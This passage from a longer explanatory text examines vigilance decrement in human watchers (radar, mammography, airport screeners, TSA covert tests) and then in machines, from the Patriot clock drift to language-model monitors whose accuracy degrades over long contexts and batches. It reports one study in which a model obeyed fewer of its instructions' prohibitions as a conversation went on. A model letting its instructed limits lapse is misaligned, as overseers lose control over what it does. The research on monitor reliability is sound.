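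The low stakes of laboratory tasks are the weakest part of the argument that professionals decline less. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that doctors may stay alert because they want to reduce illness. But the radar operators over the Bay of Biscay were at war, with ships depending on them, and their detections reportedly still fell.

People can also miss signals that last a long time. In an experiment that the National Research Council describes, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had students watch 16 aircraft for two hours on a console like a controller's. The students noticed every time an aircraft's altitude reading changed to a row of Xs. When they had to notice that two aircraft were at the same altitude, they missed 4 percent of cases in the first hour and 13 percent in the second. Their average time to notice rose from about 19 to 28 seconds, so the signals stayed on the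 screen for some time. However, the students were not controllers and had nothing to do but watch.

People noticed the decline in aircraft before anyone studied it in a laboratory, but a radar watch is also an enforced watch, so Hancock would expect a decline there. A decline among people who controlled their own pace and breaks would weaken his argument more. The mammogram readers had that control, and their criterion still rose. Hancock could answer that this is another sensible adjustment, and in a programme where 99 women in 100 are healthy he might be right. The dispute is then mainly about whether the change during a watch is a fault in the people watching.

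Driving would be a natural test of these ideas because drivers face high stakes and control their own speed. But Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on drivers' vigilance and found that the tasks had little in common with those used to study the classic decrement. Declines in these experiments therefore cannot show that Mackworth's effect occurs on the road. Researchers are still working out how to run better field studies, and *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance.

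### Jobs that still resemble the clock test

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their results to apply best to other self-paced work in radiology and pathology, and warn against assuming that they apply elsewhere. The jobs most like Mackworth's clock test are those in which a signal can disappear before anyone looks, the worker doesn't control the pace, and there is little else to do. Examples include sentries, lookouts at sea, lifeguards, sonar operators, guards watching live camera feeds, and inspectors checking goods on a machine-paced belt.

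In a test of sentry duty described by the National Academies Press, soldiers stood in a simulated foxhole for three hours, watching a realistic scene for silhouettes of enemy troops that popped up, and fired a rifle simulator when they saw one. As time passed, they took longer to spot the targets and felt less vigorous and more fatigued. The researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less. The soldiers faced no real danger, but real sentries also have to wait for targets that appear only briefly.

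Some of these jobs can be changed to let people work at their own speed. A factory, for example, can photograph its goods for inspectors to review at their own pace, much as radiologists review scans. A guard watching a live camera cannot put off looking, because an intruder has to be noticed in time to respond.

Existing rules do not follow this distinction. Guidance for English cervical screening has called for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, although the cells stay on the slide and the reader decides how long to look. None of the five field studies examined this work, so nobody knows whether the breaks help readers find more cancers or are followed by more false alarms, as in breast screening.

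## What do missed weapons in covert airport tests show?

Airport baggage screeners in Europe also work under a limit on continuous screen time, and writers on vigilance sometimes cite screeners' mistakes as a warning. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues begin their mammography paper with an undercover operation in which, by their account, screeners missed over 70 percent of mock guns, knives and explosives. In these covert tests, officials pose as passengers and try to carry a mock weapon or explosive through a real checkpoint. The tests have exposed serious weaknesses in airport security, but they are not evidence of a vigilance decrement because the testers did not measure how performance changed with time on task.

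### Sixty-seven failures in seventy tests

Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that undercover testers had got past US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) passenger checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate usually quoted as 95 percent. One tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Two years later, Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, asked a source who knew the results of a new round of tests whether the failure rate was 80 percent. The source replied, "You are in the ballpark," and added that this was an improvement.

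Both figures come from leaks, because the government classifies the results. John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office ran the tests, could describe them only in general terms. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) told a Senate subcommittee that his auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes, including some with private screeners, and that the results were consistent across all of them. The auditors had no special knowledge or training.

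The ABC News report gave a different impression of the testers, calling them "Red Teams" and citing a 2013 remark by John Pistole, then head of the TSA, that such testers were "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. But Pistole said this two years before the leak, about an earlier programme. A summary of the 2015 hearing, Office of Senator John Hoeven's *Hoeven Holds Oversight Hearing on TSA to Address Security Lapses* (2015), connects the leaked results to the inspector general's tests. If that is right, ordinary auditors got through 67 times, so the testers' expertise cannot explain the failures.

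But the auditors were testing the whole checkpoint, not just the person watching a screen. Roth blamed the technology, the TSA's procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were missing. Roth (2016) later testified in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* that the tests had covered Automated Target Recognition as well as the officers. This software reads the output of a body scanner and marks the places an officer should check. If it marks nothing, the officer has not overlooked a signal, because none appeared. Missing the fake bomb taped to the tester's back was a different kind of failure, because the machine raised the alarm but the officer did not find the bomb when searching by hand.

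Some researchers have nevertheless treated the results as the error rate of people looking at X-ray images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a paper on why some people find rare targets better than others, cites the ABC News report for a miss rate "as high as" 95 percent among baggage screeners. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat their 70 percent figure similarly. Neither number separates weapons that screeners failed to recognise from weapons that never appeared on a screen.

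### How the TSA tests itself

The TSA also runs its own covert tests. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how two TSA offices did this. The Inspection office could test any part of the system and chose its scenarios using the agency's assessment of likely threats. The Security Operations office tested whether officers followed their procedures and chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement.

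Security Operations had airport staff and headquarters staff carry out the same tests, so the GAO could compare their results. The GAO examined about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018, and concluded that Security Operations could not ensure the quality of its results. One risk is that officers recognise a local tester. In 2016 the GAO had found that the detection rates from an older programme were unreliable. It was more satisfied with Inspection's tests, but nine weaknesses that Inspection had reported since 2015 were all still formally unresolved in September 2018. The TSA had sometimes taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work on a weakness.

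A more recent audit had the same problem. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026) reports that the inspector general's testers found serious weaknesses during a classified audit completed in November 2025. They questioned whether scanners could detect threats hidden in footwear, now that the TSA lets passengers keep their shoes on. The department restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. The recommendations were still open five months later, although the former homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had told lawmakers that the department had carried them all out.

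This audit, too, is mainly about equipment and policy. Even a fully attentive screener cannot see a blade in a shoe if the scanner does not show it. In an interview for *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, warns against judging today's checkpoints by the older findings alone, because technology and procedures have changed. He wants more recent tests. The 2025 audit is one, but its results are secret.

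To find a vigilance decrement in such tests, an examiner would have to record how long each officer had been at the same post and compare early tests with late ones. A single miss rate cannot show a decline, however high it is, because an officer who misses 95 percent of weapons throughout a watch has no decrement. The tests also do not give a false-alarm rate, so even the misses caused by human error could come from poor sensitivity, a strict criterion or a lapse.

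### A European airport with a better record

Tests that focus on X-ray images give very different results. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,184 covert tests at an international airport in Europe, excluding those in which the tester hid the item on their body. The screeners found 79 percent of the items.

This does not mean that European screeners are four times as good as American ones, because the tests may have differed in difficulty. The airport ran its own tests, and its quality-control team rated how hard each one was. According to the fitted model, a typical screener at one of the airport's checkpoints would find a gun in about 82 percent of the easiest tests, 61 percent of the middling ones and 35 percent of the hardest. The team reviewed its ratings after each test, when it already knew the outcome,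 which may have exaggerated the differences. Even so, miss rates depend heavily on how cleverly the testers hide things, so it is hard to compare two countries without knowing that.

### When weapons are rare

The rarity of weapons is a better-supported explanation for screeners' errors in these tests than fatigue is. Almost no bag contains a weapon, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear.

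Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain that the X-ray machine colours dense metal blue or black and organic material, including most explosives, orange. Most harmless items appear in these colours too. Where a metal object overlaps an organic one, the machine averages the two and may show the area in green. The screener often has about six seconds to decide on each image.

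In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search displays that somewhat resembled X-ray images of bags. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in 100 did. Researchers call this rise in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, road hazards, skin lesions, mammograms and images of baggage.

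The effect is a difference between tasks with common and rare targets, while the vigilance decrement, with which it is easily confused, is a change during a watch. In screening tasks, the image also stays visible until the searcher moves on, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Watchers can become less willing to report a signal as they learn during a session that signals are rare. But an experienced screener knows weapons are rare before the first bag of the day, and so may miss them at a high rate from the start.

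### Did the searchers see what they missed?

Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 paper *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* suggested that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. Someone who has pressed "no target" 50 times in a row may press it again a moment before realising that a target is there. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

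The table gives the results for the ten people who had no such key. The values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (criterion) come from applying the earlier formulas to the average rates.

| Share of displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 1.37 |

Sensitivity stays the same, and the change in criterion accounts for the whole rise in misses. The data are too sparse to establish such a close match, since the last row rests on about six false alarms among ten people, and twice as many would have lowered d′ by 0.2. But the result agrees with the wider literature. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that studies consistently trace the effect mainly to a stricter criterion.

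People who had a key for correcting their answers missed only 4, 10 and 10 percent of the tools in the three conditions. Before their corrections they had missed 8, 19 and 27 percent, about as many as people without the key, and nearly all of the corrections reversed a miss. People without the key answered about a quarter of a second faster on displays leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit, and they slowed down straight after a miss although nobody had told them about it. From both results, Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the searchers had noticed many of the missed targets but answered too soon.

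In their experiment, misses still rose from 4 to 10 percent when people could correct themselves. The researchers could not distinguish that rise from chance, but with only ten people, this does not show that prevalence stops mattering once correction is possible. Wolfe's group also had evidence that haste was not the whole problem. When they gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, the searchers slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that people might have spent the extra time waiting to start, which would not have improved their search.

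In 2009 Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe answered the objection more directly by letting people correct their answers in a search of simulated baggage. People still often missed some kinds of rare target. A hammer among birds and fruit is easy to recognise once you look at it, so a slip is a likely reason for missing it. A searcher can more easily fail to recognise a weapon that is under a laptop and seen from an odd angle.

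Both sides can therefore be right about different targets. Fleck and Mitroff's advice holds either way, since a screener who can stop the belt and bring back the last image will catch some mistakes with little extra effort. Screeners in the airport studies took about four seconds per image, so slips are plausible. Radiologists take far longer over each case, so slips are less likely to explain the cancers they miss.

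### Trained screeners and the rarest items

Experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues as evidence that newly trained TSA officers are susceptible too. Caruso and colleagues describe radiologists and security officers as showing much the same pattern as novices.

Particular weapons may also be much rarer than weapons overall. Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied how such rarity affects detection in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), using millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in X-ray images of bags. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these items 27 percent of the time, but found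 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

A miss rate of 73 percent is close to the leaked figures, but this may be a coincidence. The players were members of the public who were not responsible for anyone's safety. Many had hardly ever seen the rarest items, so they may not have known what to look for, whereas trained officers have at least studied pictures of bombs. The comparison also leaves out the scanners, the pat-downs and the missing layers of security. In ordinary laboratory experiments, people miss as many as 30 or 40 percent of rare targets. That would be a serious problem at a checkpoint, but it is far below the 67 in 70 in the leaked results.

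Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the misses, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. The bursts led people to expect more targets in the following stretch, but they also increased false alarms, and at an airport every false alarm means opening a bag while the queue waits.

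The feedback in those bursts is important. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which rare targets made people less willing to report one only when they received feedback on their answers, presumably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a target. At a checkpoint, screeners get feedback on their false alarms whenever a colleague opens a bag and finds nothing, but they get none on the weapons that got through.

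### Putting imaginary weapons in real bags

Many airports try to correct both problems, the rarity of weapons and the lack of feedback, with threat image projection. The system occasionally inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item into the image of a passenger's bag. Buser and colleagues (2025) put the usual rate at 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the inserted item; otherwise, an officer examines the real bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a message also appears when the screener misses an inserted image.

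Airports use the scores to judge their screeners. Under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a set level must have more training, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores. The scores should therefore reflect skill at finding real weapons, and how well they do so depends on how realistic the images are.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 inserted images from their own airport. The sample included more missed images than usual. After correcting for this, the researchers found that 34 percent of images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.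 These faults appeared in 65 percent of the images of trays of loose belongings, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags and suitcases.

Screeners who learn to spot these flaws can score well without searching any better for real weapons, but the 2025 study suggests that this explains at most part of their scores. In the European airport's covert tests, screeners with better projection scores also found more real items. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a hit rate of 79 percent to about 85. Screeners still found fictional threats more often than real items, so someone who catches 90 percent of the fictional threats will probably catch a smaller share of the real ones.

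Judging one person fairly also takes a lot of images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than luck. To reach a reliability of 0.7, good enough for comparing groups, they needed 93 images per screener in the first half-year they studied and 189 in the last. For 0.9, which they regard as ideal when a score affects someone's job, they needed 357 and then 728, and nobody saw 728 in that last half-year. The number rose because average scores climbed towards 90 percent, which left little room for differences. Scores may have climbed because the screeners became more skilled, because they came to recognise the images, or both. Each library held about 1,000 images, made by showing some 250 objects from four angles, and the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year.

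The benefit of threat image projection may also depend on which weapons it shows. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people missed fewer rare letters when researchers scattered trials with known targets and feedback among the ordinary searches. But when people had two letters to look for, the benefit for each depended on how often the added trials contained that letter. If the same is true of baggage, threat image projection will help screeners find the kinds of weapon in its library and do much less for other kinds. Automatic detectors also have difficulty with unfamiliar threats.

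The records also contain hits and misses but no usable false-alarm rate. The system counts how often screeners reject ordinary bags, but many of those rejections are correct because the bag contains a large bottle of water or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. Analysts therefore cannot calculate d′ or the criterion from these data. One solution is to insert pictures of complete bags, some with weapons and some without, so that every answer is either right or wrong. Airports still need covert tests, because projection does not test pat-downs or hand searches, and a screener may wrongly relax once the system reports that it has not inserted anything.

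### Where the 20-minute rule comes from

European Regulation 2015/1998 limits how long screeners can look at X-ray images of cabin baggage. As quoted in *Science Security* (2018), from the Swiss security-screening research centre CASRA, it says they "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stay away from the images for at least ten minutes. They need not rest during those ten minutes, and usually rotate to another position at the checkpoint, such as searching bags by hand.

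Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, call the 20-minute limit a precaution without clear evidence. An airport security expert told the same research group that the limit probably came from vigilance research. The rule was easy to follow while the X-ray screen stood beside the conveyor belt, but it became harder when airports began moving screeners to separate rooms, where there are no other positions to rotate to.

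Laboratory tests of screeners in longer sessions have given mixed results. In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues had professional screeners work for four hours and found that hits, false alarms and response times all fell after the first hour. In the 2020 experiment, Buser and colleagues compared screeners who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes with others who worked for an hour without stopping. Overall performance did not decline in either group, though people became faster and, when one image in eight contained a threat, made fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes. The breaks reduced distress but did not improve detection.

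That experiment also raised a difficulty with d′, which assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Buser and colleagues concluded that a related measure, written d with a subscript a, was more valid for their task. It allows the widths to differ, and their best estimate was a slope of about 0.6, which means that impressions of threats vary about 1.7 times as much as impressions of harmless bags. Under that assumption,

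z(H) = a + 0.6 × z(F)

where H and F are again the hit and false-alarm rates, and a stays constant as long as sensitivity does. If a is 2, a screener with a false-alarm rate of 16 percent has a hit rate of 92 percent. If the criterion becomes stricter until false alarms are down to 2.3 percent, the hit rate drops to 79 percent. The ordinary d′ then rises from 2.4 to 2.8, and the screener seems to have improved. A real loss of sensitivity could be hidden by this spurious gain. If the same slope applied to Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, sensitivity there would have slipped from about 3.3 to 3.0 when tools became rare, so the table above is not proof that prevalence affects the criterion alone.

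### Longer sessions at a working airport

Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used an airport's threat image projection records to study screeners at work, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. Time on task made no overall difference to the hit rate for the inserted threats. But when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the median rate, their hit rate fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30.

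*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the baggage study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted among their field studies, tested longer sessions. The researchers randomly divided screeners at an international airport into two groups for about four months. One group worked in sessions of about 20 minutes, and the other could work for up to an hour but stop whenever they felt tired. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The researchers analysed 436,512 images from the 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions.

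| | Sessions of about 20 minutes | Sessions of up to 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 19 | 22 |
| Average session | 20.8 minutes | 34.7 minutes |
| Inserted threats found | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Bags rejected | 12.0% | 11.3% |
| Average time per image | 3.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Averages like these can hide a decline during a session. Within the long sessions, screeners rejected fewer bags and worked faster as time went on, as the mammogram readers did. Their hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. When it was high, the researchers' model implies a fall from about 87 percent fairly early in a session to about 81 percent fairly late. Only 15 percent of the images appeared during these busy periods, so preventing such periods would have raised the overall hit rate very little.

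Both field studies measured workload by the number of images the screener viewed per minute, which depends on the queue and on how quickly the screener chooses to work. A screener who is tired of the task and hurries through it therefore counts as having a high workload. The decline at busy times may be partly due to screeners rushing, and limiting the number of bags would not necessarily prevent that.

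Buser and colleagues think the results count against both older explanations of the decrement. They argue that if boredom were the cause, detection should have fallen most when screeners had little to do, and that if screeners were running out of mental resources, they should not have become faster. They prefer Rubinstein's proposal that searchers change their strategy to save effort, by looking for less time and reporting fewer threats. This is close to the opportunity-cost account, and to the idea that the threshold for giving up a search falls, which might explain the faster reading of mammograms.

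There is little evidence on screening for a full hour. The average long session lasted only 35 minutes and contained about five inserted threats, so the estimates for the last 20 minutes of an hour rest on few cases. The screeners could also stop when they wanted, though they ended only 129 of the 1,170 long sessions early for reasons of their own. In a survey afterwards, they said that screening became difficult after 39 minutes on average, and that the best session length was 32 minutes. The detection test also shared the flaws of threat image projection, because a screener can stop searching carefully and still notice a gun that looks pasted on.

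The researchers recommend considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports get similar results, first in remote rooms and then at the busier checkpoints. Of the variation in hit rates that the model could explain, differences between screeners accounted for about five and a half times as much as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined. Airports may therefore find more weapons by choosing and training screeners well than by changing session length.

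## Does a machine monitor get worse during a long watch?

Many machines have no vigilance decrement, so the rule that takes a screener off X-ray images after 20 minutes would be pointless for them. A program that examines each bag separately with a fixed formula gives the same image the same answer in the first hour and the thousandth. It may be a poor detector, but it doesn't get worse with time on watch. Its results can still worsen if the bags change.

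The argument holds only if the program keeps nothing from one item to the next. Many monitors do keep something, such as a clock reading, a running average or a record of recent events. Engineers call this stored information state. A machine without state computes

answer = f(item)

while a machine with state computes

answer = f(item, state)

and updates the state as it goes. The formula f is fixed in both cases, but in the second the answer to the same item can change as the state changes. That makes a decrement possible, though not inevitable. Chance is a different matter. A program that picks its answers partly at random may judge the same item differently on two occasions, but without state it is no more likely to be wrong on the later one.

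### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a small error in the battery's computer that grew the longer the computer ran.

When the radar picked up something that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

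The clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict a position, the computer had to convert this count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so the conversion lost a little precision. From GAO's figures, the error works out to just under a ten-millionth of a second for each tick. After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times.

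| Hours since the computer started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A third of a second matters because a Scud travels at about 2,000 metres per second, the speed implied by the last two columns. Officials at the Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its gate had shifted five times as far as that limit.

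The Patriot battery did get worse with time on watch, but not in the way people do. Mackworth's watchers declined most in the first half hour and then levelled off, while the Patriot's error grew at a constant rate. Tracking works best with the target in the middle of the gate, so the battery's chances of tracking a Scud probably fell slightly at first, but after about 20 hours it could not track one at all. The crew would not have had a gradual rise in misses to warn them.

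Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, set the clock back to zero and removed the whole error. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have lost three to five minutes of cover a day and kept the shift below 55 metres.

The crew did not know they needed to do this. The Army had designed the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, and officials assumed that nobody ran it for eight hours or more. On 11 February they received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. They released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

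The Israeli commanders had found the problem by attaching data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had not used recorders because they feared they might shut the system down. A test that ends too soon will also miss a fault that depends on running time. GAO reports that the Army later ran an endurance test to look for other such faults.

### Why earlier text affects a language model

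Companies now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to read logs, messages and records of other programs' work. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. These normally stay fixed while the model is in use, as they do in the program that checks bags one at a time, but the two programs differ in what counts as input.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Its state is its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including its instructions, the records it has received and its own earlier answers. The context window is the most text it can take in at once, about a million tokens for several leading models. *You don't need long context* (2026) explains that the context grows as the task goes on unless somebody trims it. Without trimming,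 the thousandth log entry reaches the model together with the 999 before it.

Models draw on this text through a process called attention, which gives each earlier token a score for its relevance to the next step and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the relevant evidence as

a = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^(s_j) over all other tokens)

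where s is the score of the evidence and s_j the score of each other token. Suppose that e^s is 1,000 and that the context also holds 1,000 irrelevant tokens worth 0.1 each. The evidence keeps 1,000/1,100, or 91 percent of the attention. Now add a single rival passage that scores as highly as the evidence. The share drops to 48 percent.

Liu tested this on five small open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code at the end. When the rest of the text was neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right at least 96 percent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, the same model was right only 11 to 21 percent of the time.

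The second result is less alarming than it looks because the long texts contradicted themselves. The filler sentences drew their subjects from a list of 51 nouns, so long texts always included other codes for the same river. Nothing marked one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have failed. In shorter texts without such a contradiction, the models were right at least 97 percent of the time, even though the filler sentences had the same form. This suggests that conflicting entries harm a monitor's accuracy much more than thousands of unrelated entries, which do little harm in a simple search.

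Other tasks are more sensitive to length. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested three models, including Jev, which can only choose among fixed decisions. On one set of questions, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of text to 74.5 percent with around 20,000. The longer texts may have come with harder questions, but accuracy also fell with length in tests at set lengths of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. All three models made least use of evidence near the middle of the text. Whether a model detects a signal may therefore depend on where the signal falls in the record as well as on how much the model has already read.

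### An index of "fatigue"

Some researchers have described the decline within a single run in terms borrowed from people. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, define it as a gradual loss of coherence and reliability while a model writes. They make no claim that a model feels tired. Their Fatigue Index combines three measurements, each scaled from 0 to 1 and taken after every token:

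index = 0.40 × A + 0.35 × E + 0.25 × D

A rises as the model's attention to its original instructions falls. E measures how far the model's uncertainty about the next token is above or below a normal range. D is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the instructions.

The researchers studied nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, although most of the results come from one, OPT-2.7B. Across 27,405 outputs, the index jumped within the first five tokens and then climbed more slowly. It rose with repetition in the text, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match in ordering). When the index was calculated from the first 20 tokens alone, the correlation was only about 0.4, so it is a weak early warning of repetition.

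The index is also less well founded than its formula suggests. Attention to the instructions has the largest weight, but on its own it was worse than chance at identifying badly repetitive text. A model that repeats itself also assigns a high probability to its next token, so E partly measures what the index is supposed to predict.

The main limitation in applying these findings to a monitor is that the outputs stopped at 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words, and the researchers counted repetition, not missed signals. A fall in attention also need not cause errors. In Liu's experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy until the share of its attention on the evidence fell to about 35 percent.

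### Mistakes that build on earlier mistakes

A more demanding test of steady work is to have a model repeat the same small operation many times. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* with leading models of that year, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one task, the model had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, and an answer counted as correct only if every letter was right.

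If the chance of a mistake at each step were constant, accuracy would fall gradually with length. With one mistake in every 1,000 steps, the model would get about 90 percent of 100-step strings right, 82 percent of 200-step strings and 74 percent of 300-step strings. Hou and colleagues found a much sharper drop on all 19 of the curves they measured. They describe it with an error rate that is multiplied by a constant for each step added to the string. If that constant is 1.01 and the initial rate is one in 1,000, accuracy at the same three lengths is 77, 23 and 0.3 percent. The measured drops came at lengths between 7 and 344 steps, when the context windows were almost empty.

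This rules out independent mistakes at a constant rate, but it does not show that the models got worse as they worked through a string. The error rate in the formula depends on the length of the whole string, so a long string might have been harder from its first letter. To tell which happened, an experimenter would have to compare error rates at early and late positions in strings of the same length.

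*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that they were more accurate at the beginning of a long answer than at the end. Earlier errors also led to later ones. Once 15 percent of the earlier units in an answer were wrong, only about half of the later units were right. Another study in Kutomanov's review tracked a model called Mistral Large 3 through a conversation. The model obeyed 73 percent of the prohibitions in its instructions at the fifth turn and 33 percent at the sixteenth, but it continued to perform every action the instructions required.

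Kutomanov's own task is closer to a long watch. Seven smaller models copied a text of random words and replaced certain words according to a list of rules. The words to replace are like signals, and the rest are like harmless events. Kutomanov separates three kinds of failure: losing the place in the text, applying a rule wrongly, and changing a word that no rule covers, which is a false alarm.

If a model skips a line, everything after it can look wrong. A score that ignores this would show a steep decline in detection when the model had only lost its place, which is like mistaking a lapse for a loss of sensitivity. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o mini, 74 percent of the apparent damage to ordinary words came after the answer had lost its structure. In the answers that kept their structure, false alarms were more common than failed replacements, and in 66 percent of the answers with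 altered ordinary words, the model had made every required replacement.

### When one verdict affects the next

People who use language models as judges often put many items in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether the verdict on one item depends on the others. They compared the verdict on each item judged alone with the majority verdict from 15 random batches, and the two disagreed on 8.4 to 17.8 percent of decisions. By editing one output at a time, they showed that neighbouring items and the model's earlier verdicts influenced later verdicts.

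Judging items in batches doesn't always shift a model's judgments in the same direction. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of the two judges, with 3 billion parameters, said yes more readily, which produced more hits and more false alarms. People on a long watch usually shift the other way, toward a stricter criterion.

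The effect of a long watch on a model's criterion may depend on its earlier answers. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) proposes a statistical model in which each rating depends on the quality of the item, the ratings just before it, whether the item comes first, and how strictly that batch is graded. If a "no" makes the next "no" more likely, a long watch with few signals would push the machine towards never raising an alarm, but if verdicts tend to alternate, it would not. An experiment with rare signals could settle this for a given model, but the batch studies used ordinary grading tasks.

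Past failures have a similar effect on long searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) followed four large open models through searches with many steps. Accuracy dropped sharply as the record of the search grew, long before it filled the context window of about 200,000 tokens or more. The models more often stopped without an answer or gave an uncertain one. Hard questions produce longer records, but among searches with similar amounts of struggle, the longer ones still failed more often. Telling the models to keep searching made little difference.

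### Where leading models now stand

The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at finding things in long texts than those of the spring. OpenAI's eight-needle test buries eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the response to a specified one. This similarity creates the kind of competition that Liu identified as the main difficulty. CodingFleet reproduces the scores of the two older models in the table, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the other two.

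| Model | Score at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Score at 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

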